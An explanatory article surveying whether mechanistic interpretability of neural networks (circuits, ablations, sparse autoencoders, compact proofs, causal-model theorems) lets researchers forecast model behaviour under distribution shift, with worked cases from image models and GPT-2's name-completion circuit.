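# Does mechanistic understanding of a model predict how it behaves out of distribution?

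## The question, the terms and what counts as a forecast

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input (a sentence, an image, a map of air temperatures) enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces the output, such as the next word or tomorrow's temperatures, and the numbers computed in between are called activations. A training procedure sets the weights, usually by starting from random ones and adjusting them over many examples so that the output moves closer to the right answer. Engineers design that procedure, but they do not choose the rule that the trained network computes and often do not know what it is.

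Developers usually test a trained network on new examples from the same source as its training data. These inputs are in distribution. Inputs that differ from the training data in range, style or combination are out of distribution, and a network that scores well on familiar data may still fail on them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks work internally. Someone who knows which steps a network carries out should be able to work out what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Whether researchers have managed this depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction.

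### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They cite the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where someone has to reconstruct the missing readable source from the machine code. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that the analysis has to deal with the network's internal parts and make causal claims, which researchers support by intervening on those parts.

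A two-layer transformer can learn to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. (Transformers are the design behind most current language models.) It does this with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The first head copies information about each symbol to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. The second head, in the next layer, matches the final B to that copied information, which leads it to C, and raises C's score as the next symbol. The two heads form a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out one task. Barez and colleagues note that the same behaviour involves more machinery in larger models.

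Researchers find such parts largely by changing their activations and observing the effect. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual methods. Let f(x) be the activation of some component on input x. Ablation removes the component's contribution, either by setting f(x) to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. An interchange intervention replaces f(x) with f(x′), the same component's activation on a different input x′. They demonstrate interchange on an image model retrained to classify sounds from spectrograms. The model correctly labelled one clip as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. While it processed the rain clip, they replaced the output of one module in the first block of layers with that module's output on the vacuum-cleaner clip. The vacuum-cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and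 the label changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changed the label, which is evidence that these early modules carry the information the model uses to tell the two sounds apart.

A probe is a small classifier that reads some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations recorded from labelled inputs, without altering the model. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it.

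Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The tool re-expresses an activation x as a much longer list of features h, and from h it rebuilds an approximation x̂. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. People, or other language models, then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The label is a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and sees the expected effect.

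These methods tend to give partial accounts. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to cover. Careful accounts also get replaced. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how networks trained on group operations (a family of abstract rules that includes clock arithmetic) work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both had left something out.

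### Three kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers situations that make quite different demands on an explanation.

Sometimes the input values lie beyond the training range, as when a network trained on temperatures up to 30 degrees receives 35. To forecast the output, an explanation has to describe what each component does outside the range where anyone has observed it, but two curves that agree closely up to 30 can diverge soon after.

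In other cases, every value appeared in the training data and only the combination is new. For example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat. If colour and species always went together in training, the classifier may rely on colour to tell cats from dogs. A cue like this, which works on the training data but should not determine the answer, is called a shortcut.

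An input's surface form, such as its wording, layout or names, can also change while its content stays the same. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google. A user's script contained a function randomNum(max, min), and the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the two parameters were renamed a and b, with the arithmetic unchanged, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

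Real shifts often mix these.

### A case small enough to solve

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output a third. In every training example a equals b, and the right answer equals both. The rule "output a" fits perfectly. So do "output b" and "output (a+b)/2", and so does any other weighted average of the two. More test examples from the same source cannot separate these rules, because a equals b there as well. At a=4 and b=0 they give 4, 0 and 2. (Which of these is correct depends on what the designer wanted; the training data are silent on it.)

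If the network has a single linear layer, we can forecast its behavior by reading its two weights, which are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or one half each. A deeper network is harder to read, but an interchange intervention could help. A researcher would run the network on the familiar inputs (3, 3) and (5, 5), then copy the internal value that carries a from the second run into the first. The network follows a if the first run's output becomes 5, follows b if it stays at 3, and averages the two if it becomes 4.

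The network has not received a shifted input at this point, but a purist could object that a swap so close to the input amounts to running a=5 and b=3, which is more a small trial of the shifted condition than a deduction from familiar data. Karvonen and colleagues gave their predictors read-only access to a model's internals for a similar reason, since a predictor that could intervene might obtain the answer instead of predicting it.

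An easier way to tell the three rules apart is to change a slightly and measure the output. Its sensitivity to a is 1, 0 or 0.5 under the three rules, so this test identifies the rule without examining the model's internals. The internals become useful with a fourth rule, a + (a−b)², because its sensitivity to a is also 1 where a = b.

| Rule | Output at (3, 3) | Sensitivity to a at (3, 3) | Output at (3, 3) with a's internal value taken from (5, 5) | Output at (4, 0) |
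|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (a+b)/2 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| a + (a−b)² | 3 | 1 | 9 | 20 |

The squared term is zero on all training data, so the fourth rule has the same outputs and sensitivities there as the first, and ablating the component that computes the term changes nothing. At (4, 0), however, this component supplies 16 of the 20. Someone who read the weights and noticed the inactive component could forecast the result, as could someone who made the large swap. In principle, then, knowledge of internals can give better forecasts than sensitivity tests. The example also counts against the common habit of judging a component's relevance by ablating it on familiar data, since that test would have made the decisive component look irrelevant.

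The ambiguity also arises outside toy examples. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings for which a counting rule and a nesting rule always agree. Climate emulators (learned models that imitate slower simulations or the observed record) can fail to separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sea temperature when the two rise together.

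### Telling a forecast from other successes

In machine learning, a "prediction" is usually a model's output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the scientific sense, in which a hypothesis implies what should happen under stated conditions and can turn out wrong. "Forecast" is a less ambiguous word for the scientific sense. A forecast about shifted data is a statement someone derived before using the model's results on those data.

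Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite a prediction from biology in *Position*. In 1862 Darwin examined a Madagascan orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and reasoned that a moth with a tongue of matching length must exist. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. *Position* objects that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely make such predictions in advance.

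Far more often, somebody finds a failure and then looks inside the model for its cause. This after-the-fact explanation may well be true, but a large network has so many components that a motivated search will usually find one that fits the story. A repair test is stricter. The failure is already known, but the proposed cause implies that a particular change to the data, the input or the model should remove it. Renaming the parameters in Gemma's script was a test of this kind. Errors fell from 26 to 1, which is good evidence that the names caused them but little evidence about which internal parts responded to the names. Repairs can also work for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the two-number example, adding training pairs in which a and b differ would fix the network whichever wrong rule it had learned.

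It also matters what knowledge a forecast is based on. Anyone who knows that a and b were always equal in training can warn that the network may fail when they differ. That warning is useful, but it comes entirely from the training data and doesn't specify how the network will fail. Sensitivity tests show which inputs matter and by how much. Only an account of the network's internal steps is mechanistic, and it deserves credit for a forecast only to the extent that the forecast depends on it.

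A behavioural baseline is a prediction made without looking at a model's internals, for example from its confidence, its accuracy on familiar data or a few trial runs. Karvonen and colleagues show that such a baseline can be hard to beat. They gave a predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt. They then asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour, which they had already measured by running each edit many times. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations: sparse autoencoders, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a model trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either of the two models studied, and predictors from two other companies gave the same qualitative result. The verbal descriptions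 usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The edits were not chosen to take a model outside its training distribution, so the experiment tells us more about the strength of baselines than about distribution shift. Still, it is a reason to distrust any reported success that lacks a comparison with a baseline, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's standing problems.

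### The standard and the practice

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and survives modest changes to the inputs. It is predictive if it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has yet examined.

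Their main illustration is a translation system that renders "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article. In the hypothetical training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that drives the masculine article and is active for every doctor. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the referent being male. Both explanations hold up every time on data like the training set, so reproducibility in the ordinary sense cannot distinguish between them. As in the two-number problem, they lead to different predictions only on inputs unlike the training data, in this case a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor.

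The paper grades four families of methods, and none meets all three conditions. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input, fail all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the data used to train them. Concept bottleneck models, which route their computation through concepts that people specify in advance, fail on prediction, while probes get a "maybe" on that condition. The paper is an argument and reports no new experiments, so these grades are informed judgements. It is also vague about how prediction would work in practice. It suggests that the geometry of a model's internal representations could reveal likely failures, but it does not commit to any one geometric quantity and acknowledges that the approach is only as predictive as the quantity chosen.

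Current practice falls short of this standard. According to Li and colleagues, researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on a component and checking the effect, and rarely by predicting outputs on unseen inputs. In the 2026 surveys, Cirillo and colleagues name poor performance under distribution shift as the characteristic limitation of mechanistic methods, and Barez and colleagues count guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons to want mechanistic analysis. But four of the five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate it concern other matters, such as whether a component is necessary for a behaviour or whether a finding holds under a new random seed. The fifth, human interpretability, includes predicting a model's behaviour on held-out inputs, measured by how much an explanation improves people's accuracy. Those inputs can come from the same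 distribution as the training data.

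## When knowing a mechanism should fix behaviour elsewhere, in theory

When researchers explain a network by studying it on familiar inputs and expect the explanation to hold on others, they assume that the steps they found will keep working the same way. This must be true under certain conditions, but it is hard to know whether those conditions hold.

### The condition for a forecast

Suppose a network doubles its input X to get an internal value V (V = 2X), then adds one to V to get its output Y (Y = V + 1). A researcher has checked both steps for X between 0 and 10. At X = 15, the forecast is V = 30 and Y = 31. It will be right if both rules still hold and no other route from X to Y becomes active. If the unit that carries V cannot go above 20, the output will be 21. If the network also contains a component that does nothing until X passes 10, the output could be anything.

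A network's weights stay the same when its inputs change, so in one sense its mechanism does too. But a researcher's description of that mechanism can fail on new inputs, because it is much shorter than the weights and has been checked only on a limited range of inputs. A complete description would hold for every input, but using it to predict the network's behaviour would amount to running the network.

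The same reasoning applies to causes in the world, where the links are usually a matter of probability. Let X be a drug, V blood pressure and Y a stroke, and suppose the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure, with no hidden common causes. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_v P(v | x) P(y | v).

In a hospital where the drug lowers blood pressure less, researchers would have to measure P(v | x) again, but they could keep P(y | v). Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability extends this to more complicated causal diagrams and identifies which findings carry over from one setting to another. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theory covers only cases where every assumption is a constraint on causal structure, while neural networks may exploit other regularities. The theory therefore doesn't show that a network has to learn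 causes to cope with a shift.

Predicting whether a network will be right requires knowledge of both the network and the world. Someone who knows that the cat-and-dog classifier goes by colour can predict that it will label a white cat "dog", but they also need to know that the animal is a cat to tell that the label is wrong.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn causes in order to handle enough shifts. In their setup, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which earns a score under a known rule. A shift is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one at a certain value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret, δ, is how far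 its expected score falls short of the best possible.

If δ is zero under every such shift, then for almost all environments the agent's decisions determine the full causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. If δ is small, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

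The proof relies on finding the probabilities at which the best decision switches. Suppose that treating a patient gains 3 points under shift A and loses 1 point under shift B, compared with doing nothing. If A occurs with probability p and B otherwise, treatment is better when 3p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/4. An observer who sees the agent switch at 1/4 can infer that the gain under A is three times the loss under B. Enough of these switching probabilities determine the causal model.

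The theorem also limits what can be learned from training data. Medical records in which flu and fever occur together are consistent with flu causing fever or fever causing flu. These explanations lead to different diagnoses once doctors start giving patients a drug that lowers fever. No learning method can use the records to guarantee low regret under all such shifts without a further assumption that determines which causes the other.

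However, the theorem is of little use for forecasting how one trained network will behave on new data. It assumes the robustness that a forecast is supposed to establish. Its procedure for recovering the causal model requires the agent's decisions under many shifts, so anyone who could run it would already have much of the behaviour they wanted to forecast. The recovered model describes the environment, and the theorem doesn't show which components of the network hold it, or whether any small group of them does. The proof also covers only decisions that don't change the environment the score depends on, though Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be removed.

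Researchers have found a model of the environment inside a network in at least one case. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers edited the activations that represented the board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for positions outside the training distribution.

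### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Predicting a model's behaviour from a mechanism requires identifying the right mechanism, and the usual tests may not narrow the candidates to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

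They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that might carry them out. Both algorithms passed interchange tests perfectly, in 159 different placements. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

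Méloux and colleagues respond pragmatically to their own result with an analogy from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities, but nobody needs to choose between them because they predict the same result for every experiment. Rival explanations of a network are guaranteed to agree only on inputs where someone has compared them. For example, |a − b| and a + b − 2ab both compute XOR when a and b are 0 or 1, but at a = b = 2 they give 0 and −4. Having many explanations is therefore harmless for forecasting under distribution shift only if they agree on the shifted inputs.

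These were toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large one. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Backups hide what a component does

Redundancy causes problems even when there is only one true mechanism. A network that flags customer complaints might have a component a that responds to the word "refund" and a component b that responds to an angry tone. It flags a message if either is on, which is the logical function OR(a, b).

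| Message | Intact | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only b on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every complaint in the familiar data is angry and mentions a refund, a researcher sees only the first and last rows. Removing either a or b alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. But when polite customers start asking for refunds, the output depends entirely on a. Removing both together would have shown that they matter, but a network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs to test, and a function may have more than one backup. Real models seem to contain a lot of redundancy. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that models often keep much the same overall behaviour after losing entire layers.

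Removing parts one at a time can also make useless parts look essential. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the correct output is x₂ and a proposed circuit computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, where the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing only one copy makes the output wrong, which suggests that the circuit needs both, but removing both leaves x₂, the correct output.

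### Systems that can only be run

Even a unique and correct explanation might be no quicker to use than the network itself. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay from November 2022 or earlier, argues this using computational irreducibility, an idea it takes from ecology. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip its intermediate steps, so the only way to learn its future state is to run it. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often can't do this for an ecosystem. The essay predicts that advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings will be irreducible too. Coarse models would still be useful for some purposes, as the gas laws are without tracking molecules, but they would predict only a few properties. The essay cites the Human Brain Project,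 a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a cautionary tale.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, addressed as Erik, argued that detailed knowledge can support a coarse prediction. Nobody can list the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it searches and evaluates positions could predict that it will win. The essayist accepted that such facts might turn up but thought that finding them quickly would take luck. In response to the comparison with brains, Beren said that researchers know a network's full wiring, learning rule and training data and can experiment on exact copies, none of which is true in neuroscience. Beth objected that the argument would also rule out predicting people, who are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. Another commenter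 thought that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, and that chemistry handles new cases much better than ecology does.

The essay does not show that any particular network is irreducible. Its argument is strongest for agents whose actions change what they encounter next. Running a network that takes an input and returns an answer usually takes little compute, but a researcher may not have the input, such as a measurement from a climate that doesn't exist yet. A trial run will be hard to improve on if the shifted inputs are available, but it is impossible without them, and an explanation then needs to be better only than other predictions made without those inputs.

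Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that reducing the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to an explanation a person can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph, discards the unusual cases, which is where failures are likely to be. This seems right as an objection to explaining everything a model does, but predicting one behaviour can require a much shorter explanation. For example, the rule "output a" fits on a line regardless of how many weights implement it.

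### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The most rigorous use of an explanation is to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the networks on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) proves that their average accuracy is 99.92%, but takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

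To find a shorter proof, they looked inside one network. Its attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number with the most weight. They also showed that if such a network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the more varied sequences built from them. A proof can then check the simple sequences and assume that whatever the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect on accuracy. This gives a guaranteed lower bound b on accuracy over the stated set of inputs.

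A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the model on every input, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed only around 2²¹ operations, but guaranteed 70% or less. The explanation ignores small but real effects, and the more a proof relies on it, the more of these effects the proof must assume are as bad as they could be.

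A bound like this is a prediction about inputs nobody has run, and it cannot turn out false, but it only covers the average over the stated set. The 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 errors, and a shifted distribution could concentrate on those inputs. In these networks, the copying step works cleanly only for numbers from about 7 upwards. Only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of smaller numbers, so a network could fail on all of them without violating the bound. The weights do indicate where to look for failures, and Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other input distributions. Extending it requires specifying the new distribution and the right answers, which is easy for lists of numbers but much harder for street photographs.

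### Why the bound weakens as networks grow

Suppose the explanation is off by at most ε after one layer. The next layer can magnify a difference by a factor of up to K, and the explanation of that layer adds a new error of up to t. The total error is then at most Kε + t. With K = 2, t = 0.1 and no error at the start, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The actual errors may largely cancel, but a proof cannot rely on this unless someone understands why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer. When they simplified four matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

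Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare successive explanations of those networks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in 45% of those they trained, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful bound. Proofs therefore partly solve the problem of rival explanations, because they can rank accounts that had each looked convincing.

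Researchers wrote those proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains how to generate them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single list of features. On small language models, the resulting bounds were informative within one layer of a certain type but uninformative for the whole model. Interactions between features cause part of the error. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity there. A penalty during training raised that to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

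*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how much such stand-ins can differ from the model they describe. It computes guaranteed limits on the gap between GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and sparse networks trained to imitate parts of it, for inputs that included synonym replacements. The gap was larger in later layers. Inputs chosen to maximise the gap also produced larger errors in those layers, so loose limits do not explain the increase. Current verification tools cannot handle the full model, so each layer had to be treated separately.

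Hadad and colleagues tried to prove something easier, that a circuit agrees with its network on every input within a small distance of given images. Circuits checked only on samples passed this test 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Their own method found circuits of similar size that always passed, but it took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on small vision networks, compared with under a second for the ordinary method. The low pass rates suggest that an explanation can fail even on inputs that still look familiar to a person.

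### From one network to another

Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network and then confirmed that it fitted the other 150. With language models it is less clear when a finding about one supports a claim about the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which parts of two models can correspond:

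- what they do
- where they sit in the network
- when they emerge in training
- how they connect to other parts
- which region of weight or activation space they occupy

Trott studied when and where attention heads that look back at the previous token (a word or piece of a word) appear in Pythia, a family of open language models. The study covered four model sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps across sizes and starting points, but their positions in the model varied much more. A researcher could therefore forecast roughly when such a head will appear in a new Pythia model, with less confidence about where. The study measured where the heads directed attention on ordinary English stories, so it doesn't show whether matching heads affect the output in the same way or respond alike to unusual text.

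In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation, without first having to write that explanation down. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, and then compares internal activations. If two models work in the same way, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. The score is 1 when each model is closer to the other as often as it is to its own variants, and 0 when it is always closer to its own variants.

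One comparison tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the right name to complete a sentence such as "John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which suggests that, for this task, a study of a small Pythia model could stand in for a study of a large one. But the comparison used 200 sentences of the familiar kind, and two models that share a method on those may differ on other kinds of input.

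### What one should expect to see

If the invariance argument is a good guide, a forecast should do well on shifted inputs where V stays in its familiar range and worse where V leaves it. Researchers could therefore identify where the forecast is likely to fail by recording V on those inputs, without looking at the outputs. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that if a system copes with a wide enough variety of shifts, one can reconstruct the causes at work in its environment from its decisions. A system whose training data leave cause and effect ambiguous should fail under some shift, however well it scores on familiar data.

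If mechanisms are non-identifiable, explanations that score equally well on familiar data should lead to different predictions of how the same network behaves out of distribution, and those scores would not show which prediction to trust. If networks often have backup components that take over when another is removed, the effect of removing one component on familiar data should be a poor guide to its importance under distribution shift. Removing components in groups should be a better guide.

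The irreducibility argument implies that coarse forecasts, such as which of two rules a network will follow, should succeed more often than forecasts of individual answers. It also implies that explanations will become less useful relative to trial runs as systems become more complex. With present methods, the gap between the accuracy that compact proofs guarantee and the real accuracy should widen as networks get deeper, unless researchers find out why small errors cancel.

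## Failures predicted by reading one network's circuit

Researchers who have worked out how a network does a task can design an input on which the same steps should fail, then run the network on it. A handful of studies have tried this, mostly with one network each, so readers can follow the reasoning from mechanism to failure and judge how much of it depended on the network's internals.

### Early cases in image models

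Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described single neurons with logical formulas. For each neuron in a network trained to name the kind of place shown in a photograph, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched the parts of images where the neuron was active. One neuron matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". Turning the water blue should therefore weaken that label, and when they tried it, the network switched to "grotto". Other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake.

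Another neuron, which supported the label "clean room", also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room", but this did not work across the other networks. The failure to transfer is arguably better evidence that the neuron mattered than a successful transfer would have been, because a quirk shared by every network probably comes from the training photographs, and someone could have found it there.

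Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One of its neurons responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly reported a contradiction. But earlier researchers had already found that "nobody" was among the words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so a word count would have suggested the same edit. Mu and Andreas picked their examples by hand and gave no overall success rate. Their formulas also matched the neurons only loosely. In the image network, the overlap between the area where a neuron was active and the area its formula picked out averaged only about a tenth of the total area the two covered.

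A better-known case involves CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms, including written words. According to OpenAI's summary, a "finance" neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels in ordinary photographs often fooled it as well. The choice of dollar signs follows from the neuron, but it is less clear that the neurons prompted the general idea of attacking CLIP with text. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed text-based attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images, which one can notice from behaviour alone.

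### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The most closely studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

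They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. To find the parts responsible, they used interchange interventions, taking one attention head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names. They let each change travel along only one route at a time and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Starting from the output and working backwards, they arrived at 26 of the model's 144 heads, which carry out three main steps:

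1. **Find the repeated name.** At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" (that is, they take information from it) and record its position. Other heads get the same information from the word after the first "John", using the two-head mechanism that continues A B C A B with C.
2. **Suppress it.** At the final word, "to", a group of "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) picks up this record. Their output steers the next group of heads away from John.
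3. **Copy the other name.** "Name mover" heads attend to the earlier names and raise the score of whichever one they attend to. With John suppressed, that is mostly Mary.

Wang and colleagues tested the steps separately. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, the name ended up among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the suppression heads send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. By swapping in signals from altered sentences, they could describe the logit difference fairly well as

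2.31 P + 0.99 T,

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

The account has gaps. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The circuit run by itself reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a search for particularly damaging sets of heads to remove found cases where the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart.

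### Repeating the other name

All of this analysis used sentences in which only John appears twice. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, a second mention of Mary should trigger the same suppression and count against the right answer, "Mary". So Wang and colleagues added a short sentence in the middle, as in "Mary and John went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a ball to", which a person can still complete easily.

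As predicted, GPT-2 small made more errors when an added middle sentence mentioned Mary. The share of sentences on which it preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. To test whether any extra sentence would have this effect, a control used the same templates with John in the middle sentence instead of Mary. The error rate was then 0.4%, slightly below the original 0.7%.

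This is a real forecast by the standard of the first section, since the researchers derived the kind of input from the mechanism and specified which answer the model would favour less. They concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort. But without it, one might easily have guessed the wrong direction, because a second mention makes Mary more prominent and it would be reasonable to expect a language model to favour her more. The suppression heads also behaved roughly as the forecast implied, attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

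### A second test of the same circuit

The forecast did not include a failure rate. Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a short algorithm: list the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Taken literally, this algorithm has nothing to output when both names appear twice. A model with no other way to choose between them would be wrong about half the time, but this model was wrong only 23.4% of the time.

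Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this discrepancy in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 sentences in which both names appear twice and 200 in which Mary appears three times and John twice. GPT-2 small still favoured Mary about 89% of the time on the first set. The researchers expected the algorithm to suppress the most repeated name in the second set and answer "John", but the model still favoured Mary on average.

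They also ran the published circuit by itself, and it did better than the whole model.

| Sentences | Answer implied by the three-step summary | Logit difference, circuit alone | Logit difference, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | Mary | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Mary twice, John twice | None | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Mary three times, John twice | John | 3.17 | 1.23 |

The circuit's high scores were an artefact of how researchers isolate a circuit, which is by replacing everything outside it with average activations. In the original sentences, only the second "John" mattered for detecting repetition, so the published circuit includes only the connections from that word to the detecting heads. Isolating the circuit cuts the connections from the second "Mary". Without information that Mary was repeated, the circuit always suppresses John and is nearly always right. Nainani and colleagues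 call this "S2 hacking", after their label for the subject's second mention. It has no visible effect on the original sentences, because there the second "John" is the only repetition.

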